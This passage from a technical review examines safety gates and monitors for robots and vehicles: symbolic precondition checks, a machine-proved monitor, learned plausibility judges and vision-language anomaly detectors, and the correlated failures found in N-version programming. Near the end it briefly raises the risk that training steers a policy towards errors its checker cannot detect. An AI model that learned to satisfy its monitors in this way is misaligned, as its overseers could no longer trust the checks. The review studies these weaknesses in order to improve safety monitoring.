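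Holding(*x*) ∧ At(*y*) ∧ Clear(*y*) ∧ Stable(*x*) → Allowed(put *x* on *y*)

The four conditions on the left are the action's preconditions. If the robot is at the counter with the plates in its gripper, the verdict depends on the other two:

| Counter clear? | Plates stable? | Output of the gate |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | put the plates down |
| yes | no | put the plates down at a quarter of the speed |
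| no | yes | refuse, so the robot keeps holding the plates |
| no | no | refuse, so the robot keeps holding plates that may fall |

In the last row, refusing is no safer than acting. A better gate would have a fallback for this case, such as another surface known to be clear.

The verdict can also go out of date, for instance if somebody puts a cup on the counter while the arm is moving. The system in *LEASH* (2026) therefore pauses the robot for another check just before it opens its gripper or pours something. That system's gates are learned models, but a symbolic gate could test its preconditions at the same moment.

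*SAGE* (Bui, Moon and colleagues, 2026) tested a symbolic gate on household plans written by language models. The gate is about 250 lines of ordinary code. To pick something up, the robot must have found an object and have an empty hand, and to put something into a container, the container must be open. In a simulator, the gate blocked 206 actions across four models and 38 tasks. With a planner that had no other checks, it raised the share of steps the simulator accepted by about 11 percentage points. The gains for three planners with more structure were smaller and not statistically significant. On a separate benchmark, the gate did not change how often the plans were correct.

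Bui and colleagues call the blocked actions unsafe, but most of their examples are impossible, such as taking a potato out of a closed fridge. The gate has no symbol for a clear surface or a stable load, so it would let the robot put the plates on the cup. It also updates its state by assuming that each action had its intended effect. The simulator reports failed steps, but *Physical AI* points out that on a real robot, a closed gripper does not confirm a secure grasp. If the gripper closed without the potato, the gate would record that the robot was holding it and approve the next step.

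### A monitor with a machine-checked proof

Programmers can make mistakes when they turn safety rules into code. Rashid (2026), in *LEANSAFEHRC*, excludes one kind of mistake by writing a monitor for robots that work beside people in Lean, a programming language that also checks mathematical proofs. The monitor's inputs are the distance to the nearest person, the robot's speed, the contact force, whether a person is present, the robot's operating mode and whether an emergency signal is on. It assigns one of four risk levels, and a table lists the actions permitted at each level:

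| Risk level | Typical cause | Permitted actions |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | nobody near, speed and force within limits | continue, slow down, protective stop, emergency stop |
| Warning | person within the warning distance, or speed too high | slow down, protective stop, emergency stop |
| Danger | person within the stopping distance, or force too high | protective stop, emergency stop |
| Emergency | emergency signal on | emergency stop |

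If several causes apply, the highest level counts. The monitor then selects the mildest permitted action. The main theorem states that it never selects a forbidden one. For every set of thresholds *c* and every state *s*,

Allowed(risk(*c*, *s*), action(*c*, *s*))

The proof is short because the selected action depends only on the risk level, so there are only four pairs of level and action to compare with the table. The theorem still covers every possible sensor reading, which testing could not do, and it applies to the same code that runs as the monitor.

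A monitor that always chose an emergency stop would also satisfy this theorem, since the table permits that action at every level. Rashid therefore also proved that the monitor selects the mildest permitted action. Together, the two theorems leave only one possible action at each level.

The theorems assume nothing about the accuracy of the sensors, so they cannot guarantee that the robot is safe. Suppose the warning distance is 1.5 metres and the stopping distance is 0.5 metres. If a person stands 0.4 metres away but the sensor reports 4 metres, the monitor computes "safe" and lets the robot continue, as the theorems require. The theorems also hold if somebody sets the stopping distance to zero. The table is also an assumption, so if it wrongly permitted full speed at the danger level, a monitor that chose full speed would comply with it. Rashid leaves the thresholds and the choice of safety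 measures for each application to the people who build the system.

Unlike a gate, the monitor does not take the proposed action as an input. It can slow down a robot that is moving too fast, but it does not check a command to speed up before the robot executes it. It also treats a person running towards the robot the same as a person standing still at the same distance. The case study used seven scripted states, with no robot or live sensor data.

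### Injected violations in a simulator

In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) measured how many violations a gate intercepts. Their governance layer checks each request before the robot starts and monitors the robot as it acts. They tested it in 1,000 randomised trials on a simulated arm on a mobile base. About half the trials contained an unauthorised request, such as entering a forbidden zone or handling a restricted object. In the others, something could go wrong during the action, such as excessive force or a person coming close.

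| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised requests blocked | 490 of 507 |
| Authorised requests wrongly blocked | 0 of 493 |
| Violations detected during an action | 61.3% |
| Approaching people detected during an action | 24.8% |

The absence of false stops is encouraging, but with 493 authorised requests, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6% at the 95% confidence level. Qin and colleagues attribute the result to the simulation's clear boundary between authorised and unauthorised requests, and expect some false stops in real use.

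The detection rate of 61.3% mostly reflects a setting the researchers chose. The program detected each violation with a fixed probability and did not have to recognise it from sensor data. The probability was 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% depending on the type of environment, with an average of 60%. When the researchers set the sensitivity to its maximum, detection rose to 96.4%. They warn that higher sensitivity causes more false alarms, but they report no rate of false stops during actions, so their figures don't show how many more false stops the maximum setting would cause.

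The figure for approaching people is low because the layer checked for people in only one of the four environment types, the one designated as shared with them. It did not check in the other three, including the type meant for a real robot with restricted movements. The layer would not react if a visitor walked into a room that the operator had designated as unshared.

The experiment does show the value of monitoring during the action. Two gates modelled on earlier systems blocked the same share of unauthorised requests, but they detected none of the later violations because they checked only before the action started.

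### A keep-out rule that stopped the robot

Four of the same researchers describe a much less successful gate in *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026). It was meant to keep a simulated robot arm out of a forbidden zone. Whenever the hand was in or near the zone, the gate replaced the whole action with zero motion.

The researchers tested the gate by injecting dangerous movements into six manipulation tasks. The gate reduced violations by 98% to 100% on the five tasks with one arm, but by only 35% on the task with two arms, because it tracked only one of them. The robot completed none of the six tasks with the gate switched on.

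That last result is limited evidence, because the robot hardly ever succeeded without the gate either. Four of the tasks used untrained policies, and the only successes were on the two-arm task, at a rate of 2%. Better evidence is that the gate discarded between 75% and 100% of the actions on each task, so it prevented violations mainly by stopping the robot from moving.

One cause was the zone's position in the middle of the area where the arm had to work. The zone was a 10-centimetre square, and a safety margin of 8 centimetres on every side widened it to 26 centimetres. The rule also treated moving out of the zone the same as moving further in, so a hand inside could not leave. The same gate had a more sensible rule for the outer edge of the workspace, which removed only the part of a movement that pointed outwards.

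An earlier version also had a grounding error. The program looked up the hand's position under a name that the simulator never supplied, so it used the default coordinates (0, 0, 0). That point lay inside the forbidden zone, so the gate blocked every action, wherever the hand really was. Nobody noticed at first because the test recorded violations, blocked actions and computing time, but not completed tasks. Qin and colleagues suggest checking that a movement known to be good passes the gate, and that the gate's position for the hand matches the simulator's. These two simple tests would have exposed the problems.

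### When stopping is dangerous

A stationary simulated arm does no harm, but some machines cannot simply stop. When a factory arm loses power, it coasts or brakes to a standstill. A walking humanoid that loses power falls over, as Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*. Halting it too abruptly can also make it fall, and if it has one foot in the air, it normally has to finish the step before it can stand still.

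They tested stops on a Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid, by interrupting its wireless connection in four ways, three times each. In all 12 trials, the robot came to a balanced standstill within 1.3 seconds. Twelve trials are too few to show that falls are rare, since a fall rate of about 20% would still be consistent with the result. The estimated worst-case response time to a person crossing the light barrier around the robot was 1.1 seconds. At the walking speed used in the relevant safety standard, 1.6 metres per second, the person would cover almost 1.8 metres in that time.

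A gate also depends on the robot's own balancing software to carry out a stop, even if its decision to stop is completely independent of the policy. If that software has failed, there may be no safe action left.

For such robots, a gate should check whether a stop is still possible. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) trains a network to estimate this and a policy to carry out the stop. In simulation, stops succeeded from 96.4% of 179,650 starting states and failed from about 6,500. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) demonstrates a related monitor on a real G1 humanoid.

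Rashid's table has no entry for such cases. At the emergency level it permits only an emergency stop. If that means cutting the power, the monitor would make a walking humanoid fall without violating any of the monitor's theorems. The same problem arises if the gate program crashes. When the governance layer of Qin and colleagues stops responding, all actions halt, which they acknowledge could cause failures when timing is critical.

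### Several possible states instead of one

The rule about the plates requires "the counter is clear" to be either true or false, but a vision network can usually give only a probability. Most systems keep the most likely answer and discard the rest. *Robust Task-Aware State Estimation from Pretrained Perception* (Azran and Keren, 2026) proposes giving the symbolic reasoner a small set of possible states instead.

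In their example, a robot has to put milk on a fridge shelf. The network gives a 60% probability that the top shelf is clear and 95% that the bottom shelf is. If the two judgments are independent, multiplying the probabilities gives four possible states:

| Top shelf | Bottom shelf | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| clear | clear | 57% |
| blocked | clear | 38% |
| clear | blocked | 3% |
| blocked | blocked | 2% |

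A system that keeps only the most likely state may put the milk on the top shelf and knock over a hidden jar. The proposed method adds states, from most to least likely, until their combined probability reaches a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 90%, it keeps the two most likely states. The bottom shelf is clear in both, so the robot can safely put the milk there if either state is the true one.

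Azran and Keren passed these sets to a planner, but a gate could use them in the same way, allowing an action only if its preconditions hold in every state in the set. This would give yes-or-no rules an adjustable threshold. At 99%, the set contains all four states, and the gate refuses both shelves because neither is clear in every state. A higher threshold therefore prevents more accidents but causes more false stops.

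The method also removes impossible states, such as an object being in two places at once. In the tests, it used the highest threshold at which the planner could find a plan. The share of plans that reached their goal rose from 16.7% to 32.6% on a block task and from 70.7% to 80.0% on a grocery task. Perfect knowledge of the state would have raised the share on the grocery task to 95.0%.

Much of this improvement came from the rules about impossible states. With looser rules, success fell by 16.2 percentage points on the blocks, which was the entire gain, and by 4.5 points on the groceries, about half the gain. This is good evidence that even very simple knowledge of the world can compensate for uncertain perception.

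The set can still leave out the true state. If a network is almost certain that a blocked shelf is clear, the method will probably discard the state in which that shelf is blocked. Assuming independence can also make the method's probabilities wrong. If one bag hides both shelves, the probability that both are blocked could be as high as 5% instead of 2%.

### Permission and plausibility

These gates use two kinds of rules. Permission rules set what is allowed, such as a maximum speed near people, and a factory owner can change them. Plausibility rules describe what can happen in the world, whatever the owner decides. For example, an object cannot be in two places at once.

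A policy can break a permission rule, for example by proposing to enter a forbidden zone, even when its perception is accurate. But if it reports that the plates are both in the gripper and on the counter, at least one of those reports is wrong, and a gate that has only permission rules will go on using them.

Most of the gates contain little or no naive physics:

| System | Permission rules | Knowledge of the physical world |
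|---|---|---|
| Monitor of Rashid | limits on distance, speed and force | none |
| Governance layer of Qin and colleagues | zones, objects, approvals, speed and force | conditions before and after each action, but no general physics |
| Keep-out gate of Qin and colleagues | zones and limits on movement | none |
| Household gate of Bui and colleagues | none among its main rules | a full hand cannot pick things up, and nothing goes into a closed container |
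| Possible states of Azran and Keren | none | an object has only one location |

Some rules combine the two kinds. *LabGuard* (2026) converts written laboratory rules into checks on a robot's actions, and one check prevents the robot from mixing hydrochloric acid with sodium hypochlorite, the active ingredient of bleach. The rule exists because the mixture releases chlorine gas, but the check requires only the names of the two chemicals. A gate that only matched names would miss a cleaning product containing sodium hypochlorite unless someone had listed that product.

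None of these systems has a causal model of physical change like the one in Forbus's process theory, so none could infer that tilting an open pan will spill the soup. They also lack a symbolic test for whether a stack of plates is stable. *Visual Stability Prediction and Its Application to Manipulation* (2016) trained a network on synthetic images to predict stability, and a robot used the predictions to choose where to place blocks. The guardrail in *RoboSafe* (2025) relies on a vision-language model to reason about its safety conditions. A gate for the plates could take its values for "clear" and "stable" from networks like these, but it would then be only as independent of the policy as those networks are.

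## Learned judges of plausibility

None of the symbolic gates for robots could predict whether a stack of plates will topple. Someone could give them rules about weight, shape and support, but fifty years of work on formalising everyday physics has covered only small parts of it. The main alternative is to train a network on data to judge plausibility. Its builders do not have to anticipate plates, scooters or alpacas, because all three very probably appear in the training data.

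Some learned judges predict how a video will continue and raise an alarm when the prediction is badly wrong. Others are language models or vision-language models that an engineer asks whether a scene or an action makes sense.

### A test from infant research

Five-month-olds cannot say whether an event is possible, so psychologists measure how long they look at it. In a violation-of-expectation test, an experimenter shows infants two scenes, one of which breaks a physical rule. For example, a ball might roll behind a screen in both scenes, but in one of them the ball is gone when the screen is lifted. If infants look longer at that scene, they probably expected to see the ball. The scenes are otherwise identical, so a bright colour or a fast movement cannot explain the longer look.

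Computer scientists have borrowed the test for programs that predict video. In place of looking time, they use the program's prediction error:

surprise = *d*(prediction, observation)

Here *d* measures distance, and "surprise" means only this number. A program passes the test on a pair of videos if the impossible video has the higher surprise.

ADEPT, a system that Smith, Mei and colleagues presented in 2019, predicts how the objects in a scene will move. Networks turn each frame into a rough list of objects and their positions. A physics engine, similar to those in video games, then moves the objects forward in time with some random variation. Surprise is high when the next frame is improbable under these predictions. The programmers built in the assumptions that objects persist and do not pass through one another, so a ball hidden behind a screen stays on ADEPT's list.

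Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, tested a system without any built-in objects. Their network, V-JEPA, learns by filling in hidden parts of ordinary videos. It predicts a representation of the hidden part, which is a list of numbers that another network computes from the image, and does not try to predict the pixels. The representation can leave out details that nobody could predict, such as the exact flicker of leaves. To measure surprise, the program predicts the representation of the next few frames from the previous ones and adds up the differences:

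surprise = ‖*p*(*f*(past frames)) − *g*(next frames)‖₁

The networks *f* and *g* compute representations, *p* makes the prediction, and the double bars with the subscript 1 stand for the sum of the absolute differences. Real representations are much longer, but with three numbers each, a prediction of (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) and an observation of (0.3, 0.1, 0.1) would give a surprise of 0.1 + 0.6 + 0 = 0.7.

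Garrido and colleagues conclude that a network can acquire intuitive physics without built-in knowledge of objects. They compared V-JEPA with networks that predict pixels and with vision-language models, but not with ADEPT, so their results don't show whether learned or built-in physics detects more violations. After an alarm, an engineer can inspect ADEPT's list of objects, whereas V-JEPA produces a number for each moment of the video, which shows when something unexpected happened but not what it was.

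### Scores on IntPhys and IntPhys 2

IntPhys is a set of simple computer-generated videos that test whether objects persist, keep their shape and move continuously. The video model V-JEPA identified the impossible video in 98% of pairs. On a separate test set, it did at least as well as people on every property. A version trained on only 128 hours of unique video still scored over 70% on each property.

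V-JEPA did much worse on two other collections, scoring 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel, where guessing would give 50%. On GRASP, it scored 98% on whether objects have support, but it was not significantly better than untrained networks on solidity and collisions, which matter a great deal for a robot that handles plates. Garrido and colleagues suggest that interactions between objects may be too rare in the training videos, and that the network's frame rate may be too low to capture them.

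Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025), in *IntPhys 2*, made a harder test with realistic scenes, moving cameras and objects that stay hidden for longer. Each scene has four videos. In one example, a ball rolls down a path with or without a brick in the way, and either changes course or continues straight on. Continuing is impossible with the brick there and normal without it, so a program cannot succeed by preferring one kind of motion. These are some of the results:

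| | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% | 54.7% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% | 56.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4% | 55.6% | 56.1% |
| People | not reported | 96.4% | 92.4% |

The gap between people and the V-JEPA networks is larger than it looks. The people rated one video at a time, while the networks' percentages are consistent with scoring by pairs, which are easier to judge. The main-set figures are also each model's best result from about a dozen settings. On the held-out set, 56.4% is 97 of 172 pairs, too few correct to rule out guessing. Gemini 2.5 Flash is now an old model, so its score is weak evidence about what current vision-language models can do.

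Scores published in 2026 are somewhat higher, but they measure how well a classifier can be trained to separate possible from impossible videos. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) trained such classifiers on the internal representations of several video networks, and on IntPhys 2 they were right roughly 55% to 68% of the time. These classifiers need labelled examples of impossible events, which a surprise score does not, and they are still far less accurate than people. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) adds that a benchmark score alone cannot fully separate sensitivity to physics from a general ability to follow changes over time.

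### One threshold for every scene

A monitor in a kitchen sees a single video and has no matching normal version for comparison. It therefore needs a threshold above which surprise triggers an alarm. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, tested whether one threshold could work for V-JEPA 2. They simulated a sphere falling towards either a solid platform or an opening, and made it either stop at the height of the platform or keep falling:

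| | Sphere stops | Sphere keeps falling |
|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | possible | impossible |
| Opening | impossible | possible |

Average surprise was higher when the sphere stopped than when it passed through, both over the opening and on the solid platform. That order is correct for the opening but wrong for the platform, where the sphere should come to rest.

Hristov and colleagues set a threshold for the surprise score using 24 configurations of the scene and applied it to 256 new ones. The threshold wrongly flagged about 69% of the possible clips, including every clip of a sphere stopping on a solid platform. Their figures imply that it caught about 77% of the impossible clips. Flagging 69% of all clips at random would have caught about 69% of the impossible ones, so the surprise score added very little.

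In another test, freezing a video on a single frame usually increased the surprise score, although nothing impossible happens in a still picture. Changing the colours throughout the clip reduced it. The score evidently depends on many things besides physics. The falling sphere is only one type of simulated scene, and a separate threshold for each setting would have worked better. But to choose the threshold, a monitor would first have to detect whether there was a platform under the sphere, which would require the kind of scene description that symbolic checkers use.

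### Traffic lights on a truck

Language models can use such descriptions directly. Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models*, proposed using one as a monitor after Tesla cars had reacted to unusual but real scenes. One car's software disengaged because of switched-off traffic lights on the back of a truck, and others braked for pictures of stop signs on billboards. The vision system had recognised the objects correctly, but the cars treated them as working signals. Gilpin's monitor flags reports that are probably false, while this one flags real situations that the car is likely to mishandle.

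Twice a second, an object detector described the camera image in phrases such as "a car on the road". A program inserted the list into a prompt for text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model that has long been superseded. The prompt contained a worked example that asked four questions about each object:

- Is it common to see while driving?
- Can it influence the car's behaviour?
- Can the car drive safely near it?
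- Could it cause an unpredictable or unsafe manoeuvre?

The model then classified the whole scene as normal or anomalous.

In the CARLA driving simulator, the monitor caught 46 of 50 anomalies, including all 15 cases with an aeroplane, a boat, an elephant, a robot or a train on the road, although nobody had written a rule about any of these. But it also raised false alarms on 22% of the 1,585 observations without an anomaly, and on 46% of those in ordinary drives past traffic lights.

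Elhafsi and colleagues scored catches more leniently than false alarms. They counted one alarm at any time while an anomaly was in view as a catch, but they counted false alarms per observation. In the drives with anomalies, the false alarm rate was 12%. A program that raised alarms at random at that rate would catch 72% of anomalies that stayed in view for ten observations. Random alarms probably don't explain the result, though, because two statistical monitors scored the same way caught only 30% and 48%.

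Most of the errors came from the descriptions. For instance, the object detector sometimes reported a real stop sign as a picture on a billboard. When the simulator supplied correct descriptions, the language model caught every anomaly and its false alarm rate fell to 8%. Gilpin's written rules, which also worked from clean text, had higher rates of both misses and false alarms. The two tests are too different for a precise comparison, but the language model achieved its lower error rates without a database of facts or a table of permitted actions.

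The monitor was very poor at finding ordinary perception errors. In drives without anomalies, it raised an alarm in 9% of the cases where the car's object detector made a mistake and in 42% of the cases where the detector was right. One of the statistical monitors, which estimates how uncertain the detector is, caught 80% of the mistakes with a false alarm rate of 46%. Most wrong labels still describe an ordinary street, so a monitor that judges whole scenes has no basis for flagging them.

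Elhafsi and colleagues also tested the idea on a learned policy that moved a simulated robot arm to put coloured blocks into bowls, sometimes with a distracting object on the table. Some distractors, such as a spatula with a square purple head next to purple blocks, resembled a block or a bowl. The language model flagged 86% of these lookalikes and 16% of the other distractors, which is close to what a person would do.

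These sensible judgments did not predict whether the robot would fail. With lookalikes on the table, the monitor raised an alarm in 83% of the failed attempts and in 90% of the successful ones. The policy often failed for no visible reason, for example by reaching repeatedly for an empty part of the table, and a monitor that evaluates only the scene cannot anticipate such failures. Even without any distractor, the policy failed about 30% of the time.

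### Judging real photographs

Brusnicki, Pop and colleagues (2025), in *SAVANT*, gave a vision-language model the image itself, so that a poor description would matter less. The model first describes four aspects of the scene: the street, the signs and signals, the things that can move, and the weather and light. It then receives the image again with the four descriptions and decides whether anything is out of place. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, this method caught 90% of anomalies, compared with 62% when the prompt only asked whether the scene was anomalous.

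The method is slow because it takes five queries per image, so Brusnicki and colleagues trained a much smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, to give the verdict in one query. On 1,020 real driving images, it caught 90.8% of the anomalies and had an overall accuracy of 93.8%. Before this training, its accuracy was 54.6%, barely better than guessing.

The false alarm rate follows from the published precision, the share of alarms that were right, which was 96.7%. Half of the test images showed an anomaly, so

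*f* = 0.908 × (1 − 0.967) / 0.967 ≈ 3.1%

This is much lower than the 20% for Gilpin's sentence checker. But if only one image in 10,000 showed an anomaly, the trained model would raise about 340 false alarms for each anomaly it caught.

The result also depends on the labels. Gemini drafted them for the whole collection, and two people reviewed and corrected about 5,000 of them, including those for the test images. Reviewers who start from a plausible draft may overlook some of its errors, and a model trained on similar labels could then score well by repeating those errors. The commercial models it outperformed had no training on these labels. The images also came from a collection of unusual driving situations, so the false alarm rate on routine drives could be quite different.

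Speed is another limitation. The 7-billion-parameter model took 4.2 seconds per image before the additional training. A car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 58 metres in that time. Brusnicki and colleagues do not report a time for the trained version. The larger commercial models took up to 29 seconds per image.

### Half a second per check

In *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026) focused on speed. Their observer is a 7-billion-parameter model that runs beside the driving software once or twice a second and hands control to a fallback system when it detects an anomaly. With faster calculation and compressed weights, they cut the time per check from about 25 seconds to about half a second on a powerful graphics card. They also limited the model to one-word answers, because a written explanation takes longer to generate.

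They tested the observer on clips for the hazard perception part of the British driving test. It judged five frames at a time, covering five seconds. Three versions stored the model's weights with different numbers of bits:

| Weights | Hazards caught | False alarms | Accuracy | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 51 of 66 | 84 of 180 | 59.8% | 0.485 s |
| 8 bits | 50 of 66 | 81 of 180 | 60.6% | 0.787 s |
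| 4 bits | 7 of 66 | 18 of 180 | 68.7% | 0.436 s |

The 4-bit version had the highest accuracy but was useless as a monitor, because it raised alarms in about 10% of cases whether or not there was a hazard. A program that never raised an alarm would have been 73% accurate, better than all three versions, because most of the cases were normal.

Compression did not cause this problem with still images, where the 4-bit version did slightly better than the 8-bit one. An engineer who tested the monitor only on photographs would have missed the problem. The wording of the prompt also mattered. On photographs of roads, the 4-bit version caught 47% of the damage with a detailed prompt and 6% with a shortened one.

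The 16-bit version caught 77% of the hazards on video but raised false alarms in 47% of the normal cases. At one check a second, that would be a false alarm about every two seconds. Runwal and colleagues suggest requiring several alarms in a row before the car reacts. This would remove brief errors, but not repeated alarms caused by the same harmless object.

Runwal and colleagues set a goal that at least 80% of the observer's alarms should be right, and report that it met this goal on photographs, with 82.8%. But 79% of the photographs showed damaged roads, so flagging every one would have almost met the goal. On video, only 38% of the alarms were right. The observer missed its goal of catching 90% of hazards, and they conclude that it must not be a car's only safety layer.

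### Watching a robot's progress

A robot can often wait longer for a judgment than a car can, so a vision-language model can first observe how the task develops. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes a monitor that sends GPT-4o the video so far, a task description, the elapsed time and the time limit. GPT-4o then assesses whether the robot is still making progress.

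On a simulated task in which two robots close a box, the monitor caught 77% of the failures and raised false alarms on 9% of the successful attempts. When it received a single image instead of video, it flagged every attempt. With a real robot pushing a chair, the monitor caught 9 of 10 failures and raised no false alarms in 10 successes. With so few successes, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level.

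GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to respond, so Agia combined it with a faster monitor for erratic movements. The policy plans several actions ahead, carries out the first few and then makes a new plan. For the period that both plans cover, the second monitor measures how much they differ, and it adds up the differences over the attempt:

*η* = *D*(plan 1, plan 2) + *D*(plan 2, plan 3) + …

An attempt triggers an alarm when *η* exceeds a threshold set from earlier successful attempts. The false alarm rate per attempt provably stays below a chosen limit, as long as new successful attempts resemble the earlier ones. The lowest limit possible depends on the number of earlier successes. With ten, the number available for the real robot, it is one in eleven, even when the threshold is set to the highest score among them.

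The two monitors detect different failures. In simulation, comparing plans caught only 44% of the failures in which the robot moved steadily but did the wrong thing, and adding the vision-language model raised this to 93%. It also raised the false alarm rate on successful attempts by 7 percentage points.

### How learned judges compare with written rules

These are the rates for the learned judges and for Gilpin's rules:

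| Judge | Material | Faults caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gilpin's written rules | typed sentences | 84% | 20% of sentences |
| V-JEPA 2 with a fixed threshold | simulated falling spheres | about 77% | about 69% of clips |
| Language model with detected descriptions | simulated driving | 92% | 22% of observations |
| Small model trained on labelled anomalies | driving photographs | 91% | 3% of images |
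| Semantic observer, 16-bit version | driving-test video | 77% | 47% of cases |
| GPT-4o watching video | simulated robots closing a box | 77% | 9% of attempts |

The rows report different measures from different tests, so they do not form a ranking. They still show that a learned judge's false alarm rate can be very high or fairly low, depending on how its builders train and use it.

The strongest argument for learned judges is their coverage. The language model flagged an elephant on the road as a problem without any preparation for elephants. Almost none of Gilpin's rules applied to a man looking at his phone, and Bui and colleagues' household gate had no symbol for a stable load. A learned judge will at least give a verdict in all of these cases.

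Written rules are usually faster than learned judges, but not always. Looking up a transition in a stored graph takes very little time, but AUTO-DISCERN's rules took longer on their slowest frame than the semantic observer takes for one check. Engineers can speed up a learned judge with better hardware and a smaller model, although the 4-bit observer shows that this can fail badly.

The fluent reasons that language models can give for their verdicts are less useful for finding a fault than they appear. Elhafsi and colleagues found that the model's justifications often closely followed the examples in the prompt. In one case, the model flagged a roadside building as possibly blocking the car's view, although it had treated similar buildings as normal elsewhere. If a written rule had caused this alarm, an engineer could find and correct the rule, but with a language model the engineer can only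 change the prompt or retrain it, and either may change other verdicts.

Learned judges are also less predictable than symbolic checkers. In two of Elhafsi and colleagues' examples, reordering the objects listed in the prompt reversed the verdict on the same scene. Bordes and colleagues report that vision-language models can give different answers to the same question about the same video, even with the setting meant to make them consistent. A symbolic checker gives the same verdict whenever it receives the same facts. It can still be brittle, as the rejected sentence about the penguin showed, but an error found by a test will recur whenever the test is repeated.

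### Letting a model supply the facts

Some systems combine learned and written knowledge. ADEPT and Kimbrell and colleagues' driving system use learning for perception, which is hard to put into rules, and keep the reasoning in a form people can inspect.

A vision-language model could extend this approach to facts that an ordinary object detector does not report. For the traffic lights on the truck, a symbolic checker might use this rule:

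TrafficLight(*x*) ∧ Red(*x*) ∧ ¬Carried(*x*) → Stop

The model would only have to answer whether a vehicle is carrying the light. If the car stopped wrongly, an engineer could check whether that answer or the rule was wrong. A language model could fill gaps in a database such as ConceptNet in the same way, for instance by confirming that an alpaca is an animal and that a hamburger is not. The program would store the answers so that the same question always had the same answer.

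In Elhafsi and colleagues' experiment, giving the language model correct descriptions eliminated every miss and nearly two-thirds of the false alarms. Better reasoning alone would not have prevented those errors, because a symbolic program in place of the language model would have received the same faulty descriptions. A model that supplies facts may also share some of the policy's mistakes.

In another arrangement, the model triggers a manoeuvre and a verified program carries it out. Runwal and colleagues plan to connect their observer to a fallback system that guarantees a collision-free path, but they have not yet done so because the observer does not meet its safety goals. The guarantee would cover the manoeuvre but not the decision to start it, so the car could still make many unnecessary stops.

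A language model can also draft rules for a person to review before the system goes into use, which keeps the model's unpredictability out of the running monitor. But reviewing the drafts takes work. Gilpin discarded more than half of the candidate rules that a simple script extracted from the driving handbook. A language model would probably write better drafts, and it could produce thousands of them, including rules about elephants and boats.

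But every additional rule can add false alarms. If each of 1,000 rules wrongly flagged one good decision in a million, together they could flag up to 0.1% of good decisions. With a policy that rarely errs, most of the checker's flags would then be false. Because reading the rules would not reveal errors this rare, reviewers would have to run each draft rule on millions of recorded decisions and discard any that flags too many good ones.

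## Shared errors and policies that learn to satisfy the checker

Running a checker on recorded decisions shows how often it raises false alarms but is a poor way to find misses. If the policy and the checker are both wrong about a scene, the log contains no flag or other sign to draw an engineer's attention. A single cause, such as mud on a shared camera, can produce these joint errors. Training can also produce them by steering the policy towards errors that the checker cannot detect.

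### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Engineers sometimes guard against programming mistakes by having several teams write the same program, a method called N-version programming. In the 1980s, Swedish State Railways ran two separately written programs for signals in the Gothenburg area and turned the lights red if the results differed. With three or more programs, a system can adopt the majority's answer. Estimates of the method's reliability assumed that separately written programs fail independently.

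*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for an imaginary anti-missile system and were told not to discuss it with one another. The program had to compute 241 results from a set of radar points, ending with the decision whether to launch an interceptor. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

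Six of the programs never failed, and the average program failed on 0.07% of the tests. But on 1,255 tests at least two programs failed, and on two of those tests eight did. If the programs had failed independently at the same rates, there would have been fewer than 130 tests with more than one failure.

One pair in the published data shows what this could mean for a checker. An Irvine program was right on 99.9% of the tests, which would seem to make it an excellent check on the others. One of the Virginia programs failed 323 times, and the Irvine program failed on every one of those tests. Independence would have predicted 0.3 joint failures. (Two failing programs can still give different wrong answers, so a comparison might have exposed some of these errors.)

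Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision of the task. More than one tested whether three points lay on a straight line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a straight line. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several of the mistakes that others made.

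Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each program fails on a random 10% of those and never on the rest. Each program then fails on 0.1% of all inputs, so if their failures were independent, two programs would fail together on one input in a million. The actual rate is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 10,000, even though the programs share no particular mistake. A wet road at night could be a hard input for both a vision network and its checker.

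### The dispute over the experiment

The main critic was Avizienis, who led the group at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), that had developed N-version programming. In *Software Fault Tolerance*, Avizienis (1990) argued that the experiment had measured a "casual programming process" and "classroom programmers", whereas the real method includes strict rules for isolating the teams and documenting all communication. The UCLA group also pointed to its own study of six programs, which found only one pair of identical faults among the 82 removed before acceptance.

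In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults does not test independence, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input and a vote depends only on the failures. They found no sign that the UCLA group had tested its six programs for independence. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, a NASA-led study in which one of the critics took part, had analysed 20 programs and also rejected independence.

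The evidence on independence clearly favours Knight and Leveson, but they did not conclude that extra programs are useless. In their data, voting among three programs reduced the average failure rate from 0.0007 to 0.00004, a factor of about 17. An engineer who assumed that the programs failed independently would have expected a factor of more than 600.

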